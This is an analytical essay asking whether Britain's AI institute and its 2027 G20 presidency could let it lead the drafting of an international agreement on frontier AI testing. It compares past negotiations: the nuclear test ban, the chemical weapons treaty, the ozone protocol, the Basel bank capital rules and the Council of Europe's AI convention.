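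The Conference on Disarmament reports that it had already told its negotiators to aim for agreement that year and had appointed a German ambassador, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, as their chair. In June he circulated his own draft. The conference's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) presented it as an "overall compromise package" that covered, among other things, inspections of chemical plants, membership of the treaty's governing council, and inspections that one government could demand in another's territory. A package made it harder for a delegation to reopen the part it disliked, because others would then reopen the parts it had won. The second revision, the conference's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), came in August and ran to 193 pages.

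The chair therefore controlled the final drafting, as in the test ban talks. Evans (1993) was "delighted to say that this strategy worked" and praised the Australian diplomats and technical experts. He was a foreign minister describing his own initiative, so his account deserves some caution. But UNIDIR also calls Australia's draft a positive contribution, and the timing makes it plausible that the draft helped von Wagner by showing that a complete treaty was achievable.

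Much of the scientific work went into binding annexes, which sort chemicals into three schedules by danger and ordinary use, with a different threshold for each. Phosgene is in the third schedule, and governments have to declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. An AI agreement would need similar lists and numbers, and people like Mathews are the right people to write the first draft of them.

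Australia also chose a good moment. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush had dropped the American demand to keep a small stock of chemical weapons until other countries joined the treaty. So by the time Evans produced his text, the most powerful state in the talks already wanted an agreement. Four years later Australia tried the same tactic in the test ban talks. Its foreign ministry now had practice at it, but the reception was lukewarm because Iran had already offered its own text and several states weren't ready to give up the official draft.

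### The ozone layer

Scientists played an even larger part in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and use of CFCs, then common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. In the 1970s, chemists worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone. In 1985, Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

Haas (1992) used this case in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* to support his theory of epistemic communities. He argued that atmospheric scientists and concerned officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them work out their policies. In his view, they influenced when governments agreed and how strict the rules were.

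UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the members Haas identified. They include scientists such as Farman, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. Benedick was the chief American negotiator. When he pressed other governments to accept deep cuts, he had both the atmospheric evidence and the American government behind him, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to his success.

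The United States had leverage because it was a major market and producer, and foreign manufacturers had reason to fear American trade restrictions if the talks failed. DuPont, the largest American maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Falkner (2005) examines the power of companies in ozone politics, which is easy to underrate in a history focused on scientists and diplomats.

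Britain was reluctant to act despite Farman's discovery, the most famous one about ozone. Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that the European Community was the main opponent of action and relied largely on data and arguments from a few companies, including Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once came across a Community negotiating instruction written on a French manufacturer's letterhead. Benedick was describing his former opponents and had no reason to be generous to them, but if he is even roughly right, British diplomats resisted the strict treaty that their own scientists' discovery seemed to call for.

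The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the talks, and several governments proposed texts. UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, brought the leading delegates together in small private meetings to find wording they could all accept. Tolba was a scientist by training, but he could call those meetings because he ran UNEP.

The protocol includes some of the science directly, giving each chemical a weight according to how much ozone it destroys. The solvent CFC-113, for example, has a weight of 0.8, so a country using 100 tonnes of it counts that as 80. Atmospheric chemists could calculate these weights, but not how far governments should cut. The United States had proposed eventual cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community preferred to limit production capacity. They settled on halving the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments also agreed to regular scientific reviews and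 later used the evidence to tighten the limits.

Haas's critics don't deny that the science mattered, but *Ozone discourses* (Litfin 1994) puts more weight on "knowledge brokers", who translate research for policymakers and choose how to frame it. Litfin's account fits the evidence better in one respect. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, so somebody had to persuade ministers that the risk was worth acting on without that proof. The institute's directors did something similar when they wrote to Burnham about a danger they considered highly uncertain.

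### Bank capital

Britain helped write the text that other countries negotiated from in the talks on bank capital, the money from shareholders and retained profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Bank supervisors had met in a committee in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s. Drach (2018), in *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, describes them as officials with real authority at home who served on the committee as experts for the central bank governors. A supervisor could explain a rule in Basel and then apply it to banks at home, an authority that AI testers mostly lack.

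The supervisors did not agree easily. In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suggested a minimum capital ratio of 5%, but the governors rejected it (Amrein, 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). The committee got a new mandate to work on common standards, but Japan, France and Germany opposed this work. American banks objected to stricter rules that their foreign rivals could ignore.

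Volcker's officials then turned to the Bank of England. After three months of talks, the two sides published a joint text on 8 January 1987, which the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) called a response to demands from international banks. Britain brought useful experience with risk-based capital rules. Its banks had followed such rules for several years, *Time* reported, while American banks had to meet a flat requirement of 6%.

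The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) gave each kind of loan a weight according to its risk. Suppose an American bank has $50 million of capital and has lent $1 billion:

| Loan | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, to its own government | $200 million | 10% | $20 million |
| Short-term, to other banks | $300 million | 25% | $75 million |
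| To companies | $500 million | 100% | $500 million |
| Total | $1,000 million | | $595 million |

The simple ratio of capital to loans is 5%, but the weighted ratio is 50 divided by 595, or about 8.4%. If the bank had lent the whole billion to companies, the weighted ratio would also be 5%, and its supervisors would worry more.

The weights reflect a good deal of judgement and national habit, although they look technical. The supervisors admitted that their one-year limit for "short-term" loans between banks was arbitrary. Britain weighted loans to its local authorities at 25%, while the United States weighted general loans to its states and cities at 50%. Two American agencies disagreed in a footnote with the treatment of government bonds. Anyone who drafts a threshold for AI models will probably make similar compromises, and future readers may mistake those compromises for scientific findings.

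In the joint text, the two countries said they hoped it would provide "a basis which other countries can follow". Amrein says it bypassed the Basel Committee and presented it with a fait accompli. Japan joined the two countries in an agreement later in 1987. The Basel Committee's *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987) followed in December, and the governors adopted the Basel Accord in 1988, with a minimum weighted ratio of 8%. The committee's own work had earlier pointed to 10% and then 9%. Amrein calls 8% a compromise, and most large banks were already close to it.

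Scholars disagree about why the other countries accepted the joint approach. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American policymakers wanted to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones, and that the accord offered no joint gains. They say the other countries agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to make the status quo unsustainable. Japanese banks did have unusually low capital, were growing fast, and feared losing access to New York and London.

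Knowledge has a larger role in another explanation. Supervisors in several countries had come to believe that banks were taking risks their capital couldn't cover, particularly after the Latin American debt crisis of 1982. The idea of weighting assets by risk came from earlier work in national and European bodies. Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, combines the two explanations, attributing the agreement to political power together with a shared purpose in the United States and Britain. He was writing in the journal issue in which Haas set out his theory, but he did not claim that the central bankers were an epistemic community.

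Kapstein's version is the most convincing. Power explains why the Basel talks sped up so sharply after January 1987, when the supervisors knew little more than they had in 1986. But it doesn't explain why the text used risk weights, or why Japan's finance ministry saw some benefit in rules that would help it strengthen its banks. Japan also won a concession that let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shares towards the secondary part of their capital, though it had wanted 70%. Later adoption was largely voluntary. Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had applied the accord by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism.

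Of the five cases, this one reflects best on Britain and would be the hardest to repeat. The Bank of England had expertise, legal influence over banks in London and a powerful partner that wanted the same text. Of these, the AI institute has the expertise. The equivalent in AI would be a joint proposal from the British and American testing centres, backed by a White House willing to apply it to American developers. Other governments would then have to take the proposal seriously, even if they thought its tests were mediocre.

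### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Experts from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have already contributed to an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The Council adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Turing Institute is separate from the government's AI Security Institute.

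After a feasibility study in December 2020, a Council of Europe committee began to set out possible elements of a legal framework for AI. The Alan Turing Institute got involved early. It researched how organisations could put the framework's principles into practice and published a proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*. It continued the work with researchers at Queen Mary University of London and with comments from governments and civil society groups. The work became HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

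A user of HUDERIA first works out what the AI system does and who it might affect, then consults those people, judges the risks in detail and plans how to reduce them. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* gives the example of a recruitment system that turns out to be biased against some groups. The organisation might then plan to adjust the algorithm or add human checks, and would repeat the assessment as circumstances changed.

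The committee's Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider, prepared the treaty's early drafts with help from the Council of Europe's secretariat, and governments negotiated from those. The researchers did not draft the treaty. The United States, Israel, Australia and several other non-member states took part in the negotiations, and the Council of Europe says 68 representatives from civil society, academia and industry were also involved in developing the treaty.

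Much of the bargaining was about private companies. Some governments wanted the convention to bind companies as firmly as public bodies, while the United States wanted more freedom, and no method of impact assessment could have settled that dispute. The final text lets each government either apply the convention's main duties to companies or deal with the risks they create by other means.

The convention requires governments to identify, assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't include HUDERIA, the Turing method for doing so. The committee adopted HUDERIA in November 2024, more than two months after the convention opened for signature. eucrim's *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments* notes that HUDERIA is not binding and is not intended as an aid to interpreting the convention. A government can therefore follow the convention while using a different method, and its critics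 can't cite HUDERIA as the official interpretation.

This is weaker than what Marshall's colleagues achieved, since governments put their monitoring network into the test ban treaty itself. But guidance can matter in practice, because an official who has to carry out a vague duty may welcome a finished method. The Council of Europe has also kept developing HUDERIA. According to the OECD, in 2026 the Council approved a more detailed model for using it. Rachovitsa counts HUDERIA among Britain's real contributions to international AI governance, which seems fair.

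An agreement on frontier testing would probably need more technical text than this case suggests. The convention sets broad duties that a government can meet in many ways. A ban on releasing models above a danger threshold would be meaningless without a test for that threshold, so its drafters would have to settle at least part of the testing method in the agreement itself.

### What the five cases have in common

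The cases are easiest to compare side by side:

| Negotiation | Main experts | Who wrote the text that became the basis | Where the experts' work went | What did most to decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Seismologists from many countries | The Dutch chair | The treaty's monitoring network | Support from the nuclear powers, then a UN vote |
| Chemical weapons, 1992 | Government chemists, with advice from industry | The German chair, after an Australian model text | Binding lists of chemicals and inspection rules | American willingness, a deadline and the chair's package |
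| Ozone, 1987 | Atmospheric scientists | UNEP and several governments | Weights for each chemical and scientific reviews | Evidence of harm, American pressure and changes in industry |
| Bank capital, 1988 | Bank supervisors | The United States and Britain, then the Basel Committee | The central rule | Control of financial markets, shared aims and a concession to Japan |
| AI and human rights, 2024 | Researchers in London | The Swiss chair and the secretariat | Separate, non-binding guidance | Bargaining over private companies |

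Delegations in these negotiations never gave a country the drafting role mainly because it had the best experts. Three of the final drafts came from a chair, as Tallberg's account of why states give chairs power would predict. UNEP had a similar advantage in the ozone talks because it had convened them. The United States and Britain held no such position when they wrote their banking proposal, but they had the major financial markets. Australia came closest to earning a drafting role through skill, but its chemical weapons text served as material for someone else's draft.

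The experts' work lasted when governments couldn't carry out an agreement's main duty without it. A test ban needed a way to detect tests, and limits on CFCs needed a way to add up different chemicals. But governments could promise to manage AI's risks to human rights without first choosing a method. This supports the view that expertise gives a country influence over the technical parts of an agreement, provided that the institute works on a duty that depends on measurement.

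Bank capital rules don't fit that view neatly, because the risk weights were both the technical detail and the main political bargain. The same might be true of a testing threshold if it were the central article of an AI agreement.

The test ban experts also had far more time than the AI institutes have had. They had worked together for over 17 years by the time treaty negotiations opened in January 1994, so delegates already knew Marshall and what the monitoring network could do. The network of AI institutes began in 2024, and its members are still learning why they get different scores on the same test.

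Five cases can't establish a general rule about experts and drafting. If technical standing gives a country the lead in drafting in one negotiation out of five, a random sample of five would still include no such case about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These five are not a random sample either. All of them ended with an agreed text, so they exclude talks where experts wrote a good draft and governments walked away, as well as talks that collapsed because nobody could solve the technical problem.

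The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. In 1992, the chemical weapons talks had a willing superpower, a firm deadline, a skilled chair and a good Australian draft, and we can't know what would have happened without one of them. Some of the best accounts come from participants such as Evans and Benedick, who naturally remember their own side's work as important. Adding the Biological Weapons Convention, for which Britain proposed an early draft in 1969, could make Britain look stronger.

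## Whether the G20 presidency gives Britain the pen

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and the country in that role writes the first draft of nearly everything the leaders adopt. In the nuclear test ban and chemical weapons talks, the chair likewise wrote the draft that the other delegations ended up working from. Because the G20 presidency rotates among members, writing the draft won't show that the institute earned Britain that role, but what happens to the draft might.

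### How the G20 writes a declaration

The G20 has no charter and no permanent secretariat, so each year's presidency does a secretariat's work. It picks the themes, calls the meetings, invites guests and prepares the drafts. It also consults the previous and next chairs, which for Britain in 2027 are the United States and South Korea.

The G20 presidency has considerable power over invitations and the agenda. Donald Trump announced in November 2025 that South Africa, a full member, would not be invited to the 2026 summit. Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting': sources* that the United States had also cut down the year's agenda.

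Each leader appoints a sherpa, a senior official who negotiates on the leader's behalf. Working groups of officials prepare statements for ministers during the year, and the presidency draws on these to draft the leaders' declaration. The sherpas send comments, meet several times and argue over the disputed wording in brackets, often until the night before the summit. Leaders seldom edit the text themselves.

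G20 members adopt a declaration without a vote, provided nobody objects strongly enough to stop it, and it isn't legally binding. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a declaration can still matter because governments cite the agreed language when they act at home.

This procedure would change the imagined agreement on testing before release. Its central article had a choice between "shall" and "should", and a bracketed period of 30 days. A G20 version might read:

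> We encourage members, as appropriate under national circumstances, to support the voluntary evaluation of frontier AI models before their release.

The sentence is invented, but its hedges are typical. In the G20 innovation statement of September 2026, ministers used the phrase "as appropriate under national circumstances" and repeated "voluntary" three times in one sentence about training workers.

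A presidency that can't get consensus can still publish a text. It can issue one that a member accepts only in part. In September 2026, China objected to language on trade imbalances and debt in the finance ministers' statement, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). The presidency can also report on a meeting in its own name, as South Africa did for an AI task force in the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025).

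South Africa went further at the Johannesburg summit that November, which the United States boycotted. It insisted that the leaders' text "cannot be renegotiated", and the summit adopted it, according to SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*. So Britain can be almost certain of publishing an AI text in 2027, but much less sure that the United States and China will agree to it.

### What changed when the chair changed

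The chair changes every year, so comparing G20 texts on AI gives a rough idea of how much the office matters. The G20's digital economy ministers (2024), meeting under Brazil's presidency, reaffirmed the importance of "building safety, resilience, security and trust". South Africa's 2025 statement listed "fair, inclusive, safe, secure, trustworthy, responsible" among the qualities AI should have. The 2026 innovation statement, written under the American presidency, uses the word "safety" once, in a list of kinds of data that AI could help compare. The word doesn't appear in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers adopted at the same meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.

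Test results can't explain this change, because the evidence that AI models could do harm grew over those two years. But who held the chair may not fully explain it either. The American government changed in January 2025, and the new one could have resisted safety language whether or not it held the chair. South Africa's statement kept that language after Trump took office, but a statement in the chair's name didn't need American consent.

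The G20's approach to AI also had more continuity than the missing word suggests. Turobov (2025) analysed nine years of G20 documents and found a consistently cooperative approach to AI across presidencies. The ministers at Chapel Hill acknowledged the G20's earlier AI principles, so the American drafters started from existing work.

The Carolina Principles list 24 aims, including that governments should write new rules only for gaps in existing law and should consider what is lost by adopting a technology late. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, said that a working group had finished the principles in a few months and that adopting them didn't mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). The work went quickly partly because the principles required little of the governments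 adopting them.

Even so, the United States doesn't seem to have got everything it wanted. On 1 September a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, Stan reported. The text that ministers agreed the next day contains no such request. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The last phrase looks like a concession, perhaps to Canada, which had signalled it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

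As chair, the United States had to accept a vaguer sentence than the one it had announced, even though it had far more leverage over AI than anyone else. Britain will have the chair without that leverage.

### From the UN speech to the Manchester Compact

While Keir Starmer was prime minister, economic themes rather than AI were expected to dominate Britain's G20 presidency, as the title of The London Weekly's *Growth and global stability to dominate UK-hosted G20 summit in 2027* indicates. Andy Burnham seemed unlikely to change this. Shortly before Burnham took office in July 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

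In September, on his way to the UN General Assembly, Burnham told reporters that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again, though he didn't want to be a "doom-monger", according to Stanciuc. He was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

Burnham was due to address the General Assembly on the evening of 22 September. He was to ask countries to work together on using AI for good and promise that Britain would take the lead. The next day, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reported his view that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. The Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) announced that leaders would meet there on 27 and 28 November 2027.

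In early November Burnham told The Economist that global standards for regulating AI would be the summit's theme. Britain hoped to mediate between the United States and China, building on the institute's research, and he admitted that it wouldn't be easy to find controls both would accept. The Russian state news agency Sputnik relayed these remarks in *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026).

On 30 November, the day the institute's letter came out, Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails for the agreement:

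- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public good, especially in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

These are far from a draft. The second and third could become verifiable duties once negotiators had decided what counts as an incident and who counts as independent. The first is much harder to write as a duty because the directors have doubts about current safety techniques. The fourth is mostly an aspiration, and few governments would object to it.

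The institute's standards are supposed to fill in some of the detail. Burnham promised that they would appear before the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026), but there was no sign of them by 5 December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) summarises a Politico analysis from that week, which said that Britain's first task in the G20 would be to win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, based on the four guardrails.

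If the standards arrive on time, they will probably be too late to affect the Miami declaration. Sherpas have usually settled most of the text by nine days before a summit, and the American presidency is in charge of this one. The standards' influence will depend more on the first months of 2027, when Britain decides how much of them to put into its own drafts. It will then have less than a year, which is enough time to negotiate something like the Carolina Principles but very little to agree on a method of testing frontier models.

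### What Washington might accept

The American position has softened since September, but mainly on domestic policy. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the White House had finished an unpublished framework for reviewing some frontier models before deployment. Officials were also debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers police their own industry. According to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the EU and the United States often ended up addressing the same safety concerns. In October the White House let the institute regain its early access to American models.

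None of this is support for an international agreement. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington on 25 September, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Less than two weeks before Burnham proposed his compact, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

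Washington is getting more interested in checking frontier models but is no more willing than before to give other countries a say in it. A British draft could accommodate this by asking each government to make its own checks and describe them in common terms, without creating a new body or giving foreigners a right to inspect anything. Such an agreement would be much weaker than the third guardrail sounds, but American officials would have fewer reasons to refuse it.

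It might even suit some American companies. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, called for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, which are close to Burnham's second guardrail. But one of its headings was "The United States should lead", so OpenAI may want much of what Britain would put in the compact but prefer that the American government write it.

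The companies' views matter because the White House often shares them. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reported that US aims at Chapel Hill largely matched those of the biggest AI firms, which want either less regulation or a role in shaping the rules.

### What Beijing might accept

Xi sounds much closer to Burnham than Trump does. Mills reports that Xi called in Washington for AI to remain "under human control", and Burnham's core principle is that humans must always retain control. China might therefore willingly sign a sentence about human control, but such a sentence doesn't commit anyone to much.

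At Chapel Hill, China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for international AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The institute's standards, by contrast, will come from a British ministry and go to a group of 21 members. Britain could offer to send whatever the G20 agrees on to the UN, but this would probably make the text less attractive to Washington.

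Meanwhile, Trump and Xi have agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. If they succeed, Britain could spread their arrangement to the other G20 members, much as the Basel Committee took up the banking rules that the United States and Britain had written. That would be useful and might be the most realistic route to the second guardrail, but the United States and China would have written the important part of the agreement.

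Chatham House is right that Britain needs both of them on board. Either can block a declaration, and they want nearly opposite things from an international process. Britain's claim to be an honest broker rests on the hope that they need an intermediary, which is plausible when talks between them stall and less so when those talks are going well.

### Disagreement in London

The British government isn't entirely united either. According to Enikos, Politico's analysis counted turbulence within the government among Burnham's obstacles. Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give the AI minister a seat in cabinet. He also said it was inconceivable how much more important AI had become during his four months in office, and some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked the remark on WhatsApp.

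The WhatsApp messages are gossip, and a prime minister who changes his mind after hearing evidence deserves some credit. But foreign sherpas may wonder how long Burnham's interest will last, because his G20 plan for AI is less than three months old and the Manchester summit is almost a year away.

Parliament is a bigger problem because, according to Business Quarter, its members are pressing for stronger oversight at home. As long as Burnham puts the international agreement first, an American or Chinese sherpa could reasonably ask why other countries should promise independent checks that British law doesn't require.

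If consensus looks impossible, Britain could settle for a smaller group. In Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), published before the UN speech, the think tank argued that "coalitions of the willing" should be an overarching goal of British policy, including during the G20 year. Burnham would then have to choose between a weak text with every member and a stronger one without the countries that build most frontier models:

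| Form of text | Who has to agree | What Britain could probably include |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration | Every G20 member | The guardrails in general terms |
| Declaration with recorded objections | Most members | Somewhat firmer wording, with the objectors on record |
| Chair's statement | Nobody but Britain | Anything it likes |
| Compact among willing states | Those that join | Deadlines, test methods and checks on developers |

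The institute would have the largest role in a compact among willing states, since only that form of agreement leaves much room for technical detail. Many of the likely members already work with the institute. Their support would be evidence that Britain can lead the drafting, but only among governments that were fairly easy to persuade.

### The London summit of 2009

Burnham hopes to follow Gordon Brown's example, according to Enikos. Brown was the last British leader to chair a G20 summit, in London on 2 April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

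The leaders announced a $1.1 trillion programme. It consisted of $500 billion for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend, $250 billion in the IMF's own reserve asset, $250 billion to support trade and $100 billion for development banks. Some of this wasn't new, since Japan and the European Union had already promised the IMF about $100 billion each. The leaders also turned a loose forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a stronger mandate.

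Brown's government worked hard for this result, and combining separate pledges into one very large total was a clever way to calm the markets. But he had advantages that Burnham lacks. The crisis had already happened, and governments had raised the G20 to leaders' level in 2008 in response (Snower 2026, *Towards Reconstitution of the G20*). Banks were failing in several countries and trade was collapsing, so every leader in London was losing money and votes by the week.

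The London summit fits Wilkinson and colleagues' argument about crises well. Britain's nearest equivalent to such a crisis today is the recent cyberattack on its Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said had probably involved AI tools. The attack is serious for Britain, but no other government will change its AI policy because of it.

Economic weight mattered too. The American Treasury had proposed the $500 billion increase for the IMF three weeks before the summit, so the programme's largest item already had the strongest member's support. Britain also had economic weight because London was one of the world's two main financial centres. The Bretton Woods Project's *Britain as a global financial superpower* (2026) argues that the City of London and the Overseas Territories still give the country extraordinary structural influence over finance. Britain has no comparable influence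 over AI.

Brown also inherited a better starting text than Burnham will. In Washington in November 2008, leaders had agreed on a plan of action for financial reform, with some deadlines just before the London summit. Burnham will inherit the Carolina Principles and any statement the leaders make in Miami.

I think the crisis and American support explain most of the London result, and that British chairing made it somewhat larger and much tidier.

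A smaller episode at the same summit is more useful for judging the institute's chances. The leaders considered two documents by technical bodies. They agreed to "endorse and implement" principles on bankers' pay from the Financial Stability Forum, the body they were about to strengthen. But they only "noted" a list of tax havens from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. France had wanted more, while China, which isn't an OECD member, feared for Hong Kong and Macau. American officials said Barack Obama suggested the compromise.

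In a G20 text, to "note" a document is to acknowledge that it exists, while to "endorse" it is to accept what it says. China had just been invited to join the Financial Stability Forum and had no seat at the OECD. It has no seat in the institutes' network either. If Britain asks leaders in 2027 to endorse standards by the institute or the network, it should expect them to offer to "note" the standards instead.

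### How to tell the institute's influence from the chair's

A British-drafted paragraph in the Manchester declaration would, by itself, show only that Britain was in the chair. To credit the institute, an observer would need to trace particular words from the institute's published standards, through Britain's first draft, into the text that leaders adopted.

The wording would also have to be something other governments might have rejected. "Humans must retain control of AI" wouldn't count, since Xi already says much the same. A definition of a reportable incident would be better evidence, particularly if the institute wrote the first draft and an American or Chinese delegation had tried to replace it.

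Britain will also draft the declaration's paragraphs on trade, growth and development, where it has no institute behind it, and these can be compared with the paragraphs on AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that delegations keep 60% of Britain's proposed sentences on those other subjects. If they also keep about 60% of the sentences on AI, holding the chair is enough to explain the result. If they keep 85%, the institute may have added something, though the AI sentences might just have been blander. Outsiders seldom see every draft, but British officials could make the comparison themselves.

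Britain controls the draft only during its presidency, so a mandate that lasted longer would be stronger evidence that the institute's technical standing can give Britain the lead. Leaders might, for example, ask the institute to lead the writing of a common testing method for 2028 or later. Britain would then have the job because other members chose it, not because it held the presidency.

The Financial Stability Board shows that a G20 summit can create something lasting. The board still reports to G20 finance ministers, and in 2026, according to Stan, its chair told them that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. But in 2009 the leaders gave the mandate to an international board, not to Britain. British influence on the board has since depended on London's place in finance and on people such as Mark Carney and Andrew Bailey, two governors of the Bank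 of England who have chaired it.

Washington's dislike of new oversight bodies makes a new board for AI unlikely in 2027. Britain would do better to ask the G20 to give the work to an existing body, and the Chapel Hill statement gives it an opening. Ministers there encouraged all G20 members to "advance measurement science for AI". A British sherpa could quote that line and propose that the institutes' network, which Britain coordinates and the United States belongs to, write the measurement method. China would want a way to take part, perhaps as an observer or through a joint group with the UN's scientific panel. American officials could respond by quoting the same statement's line that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs".

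South Korea takes over the presidency in 2028. Its institute belongs to the network and has already built tests on Inspect, so South Korea may be as friendly a successor as Britain could hope for. If South Korea keeps a British text as the basis for further talks, when it could just as easily write its own, Britain will be leading the drafting for some reason other than having held the presidency.
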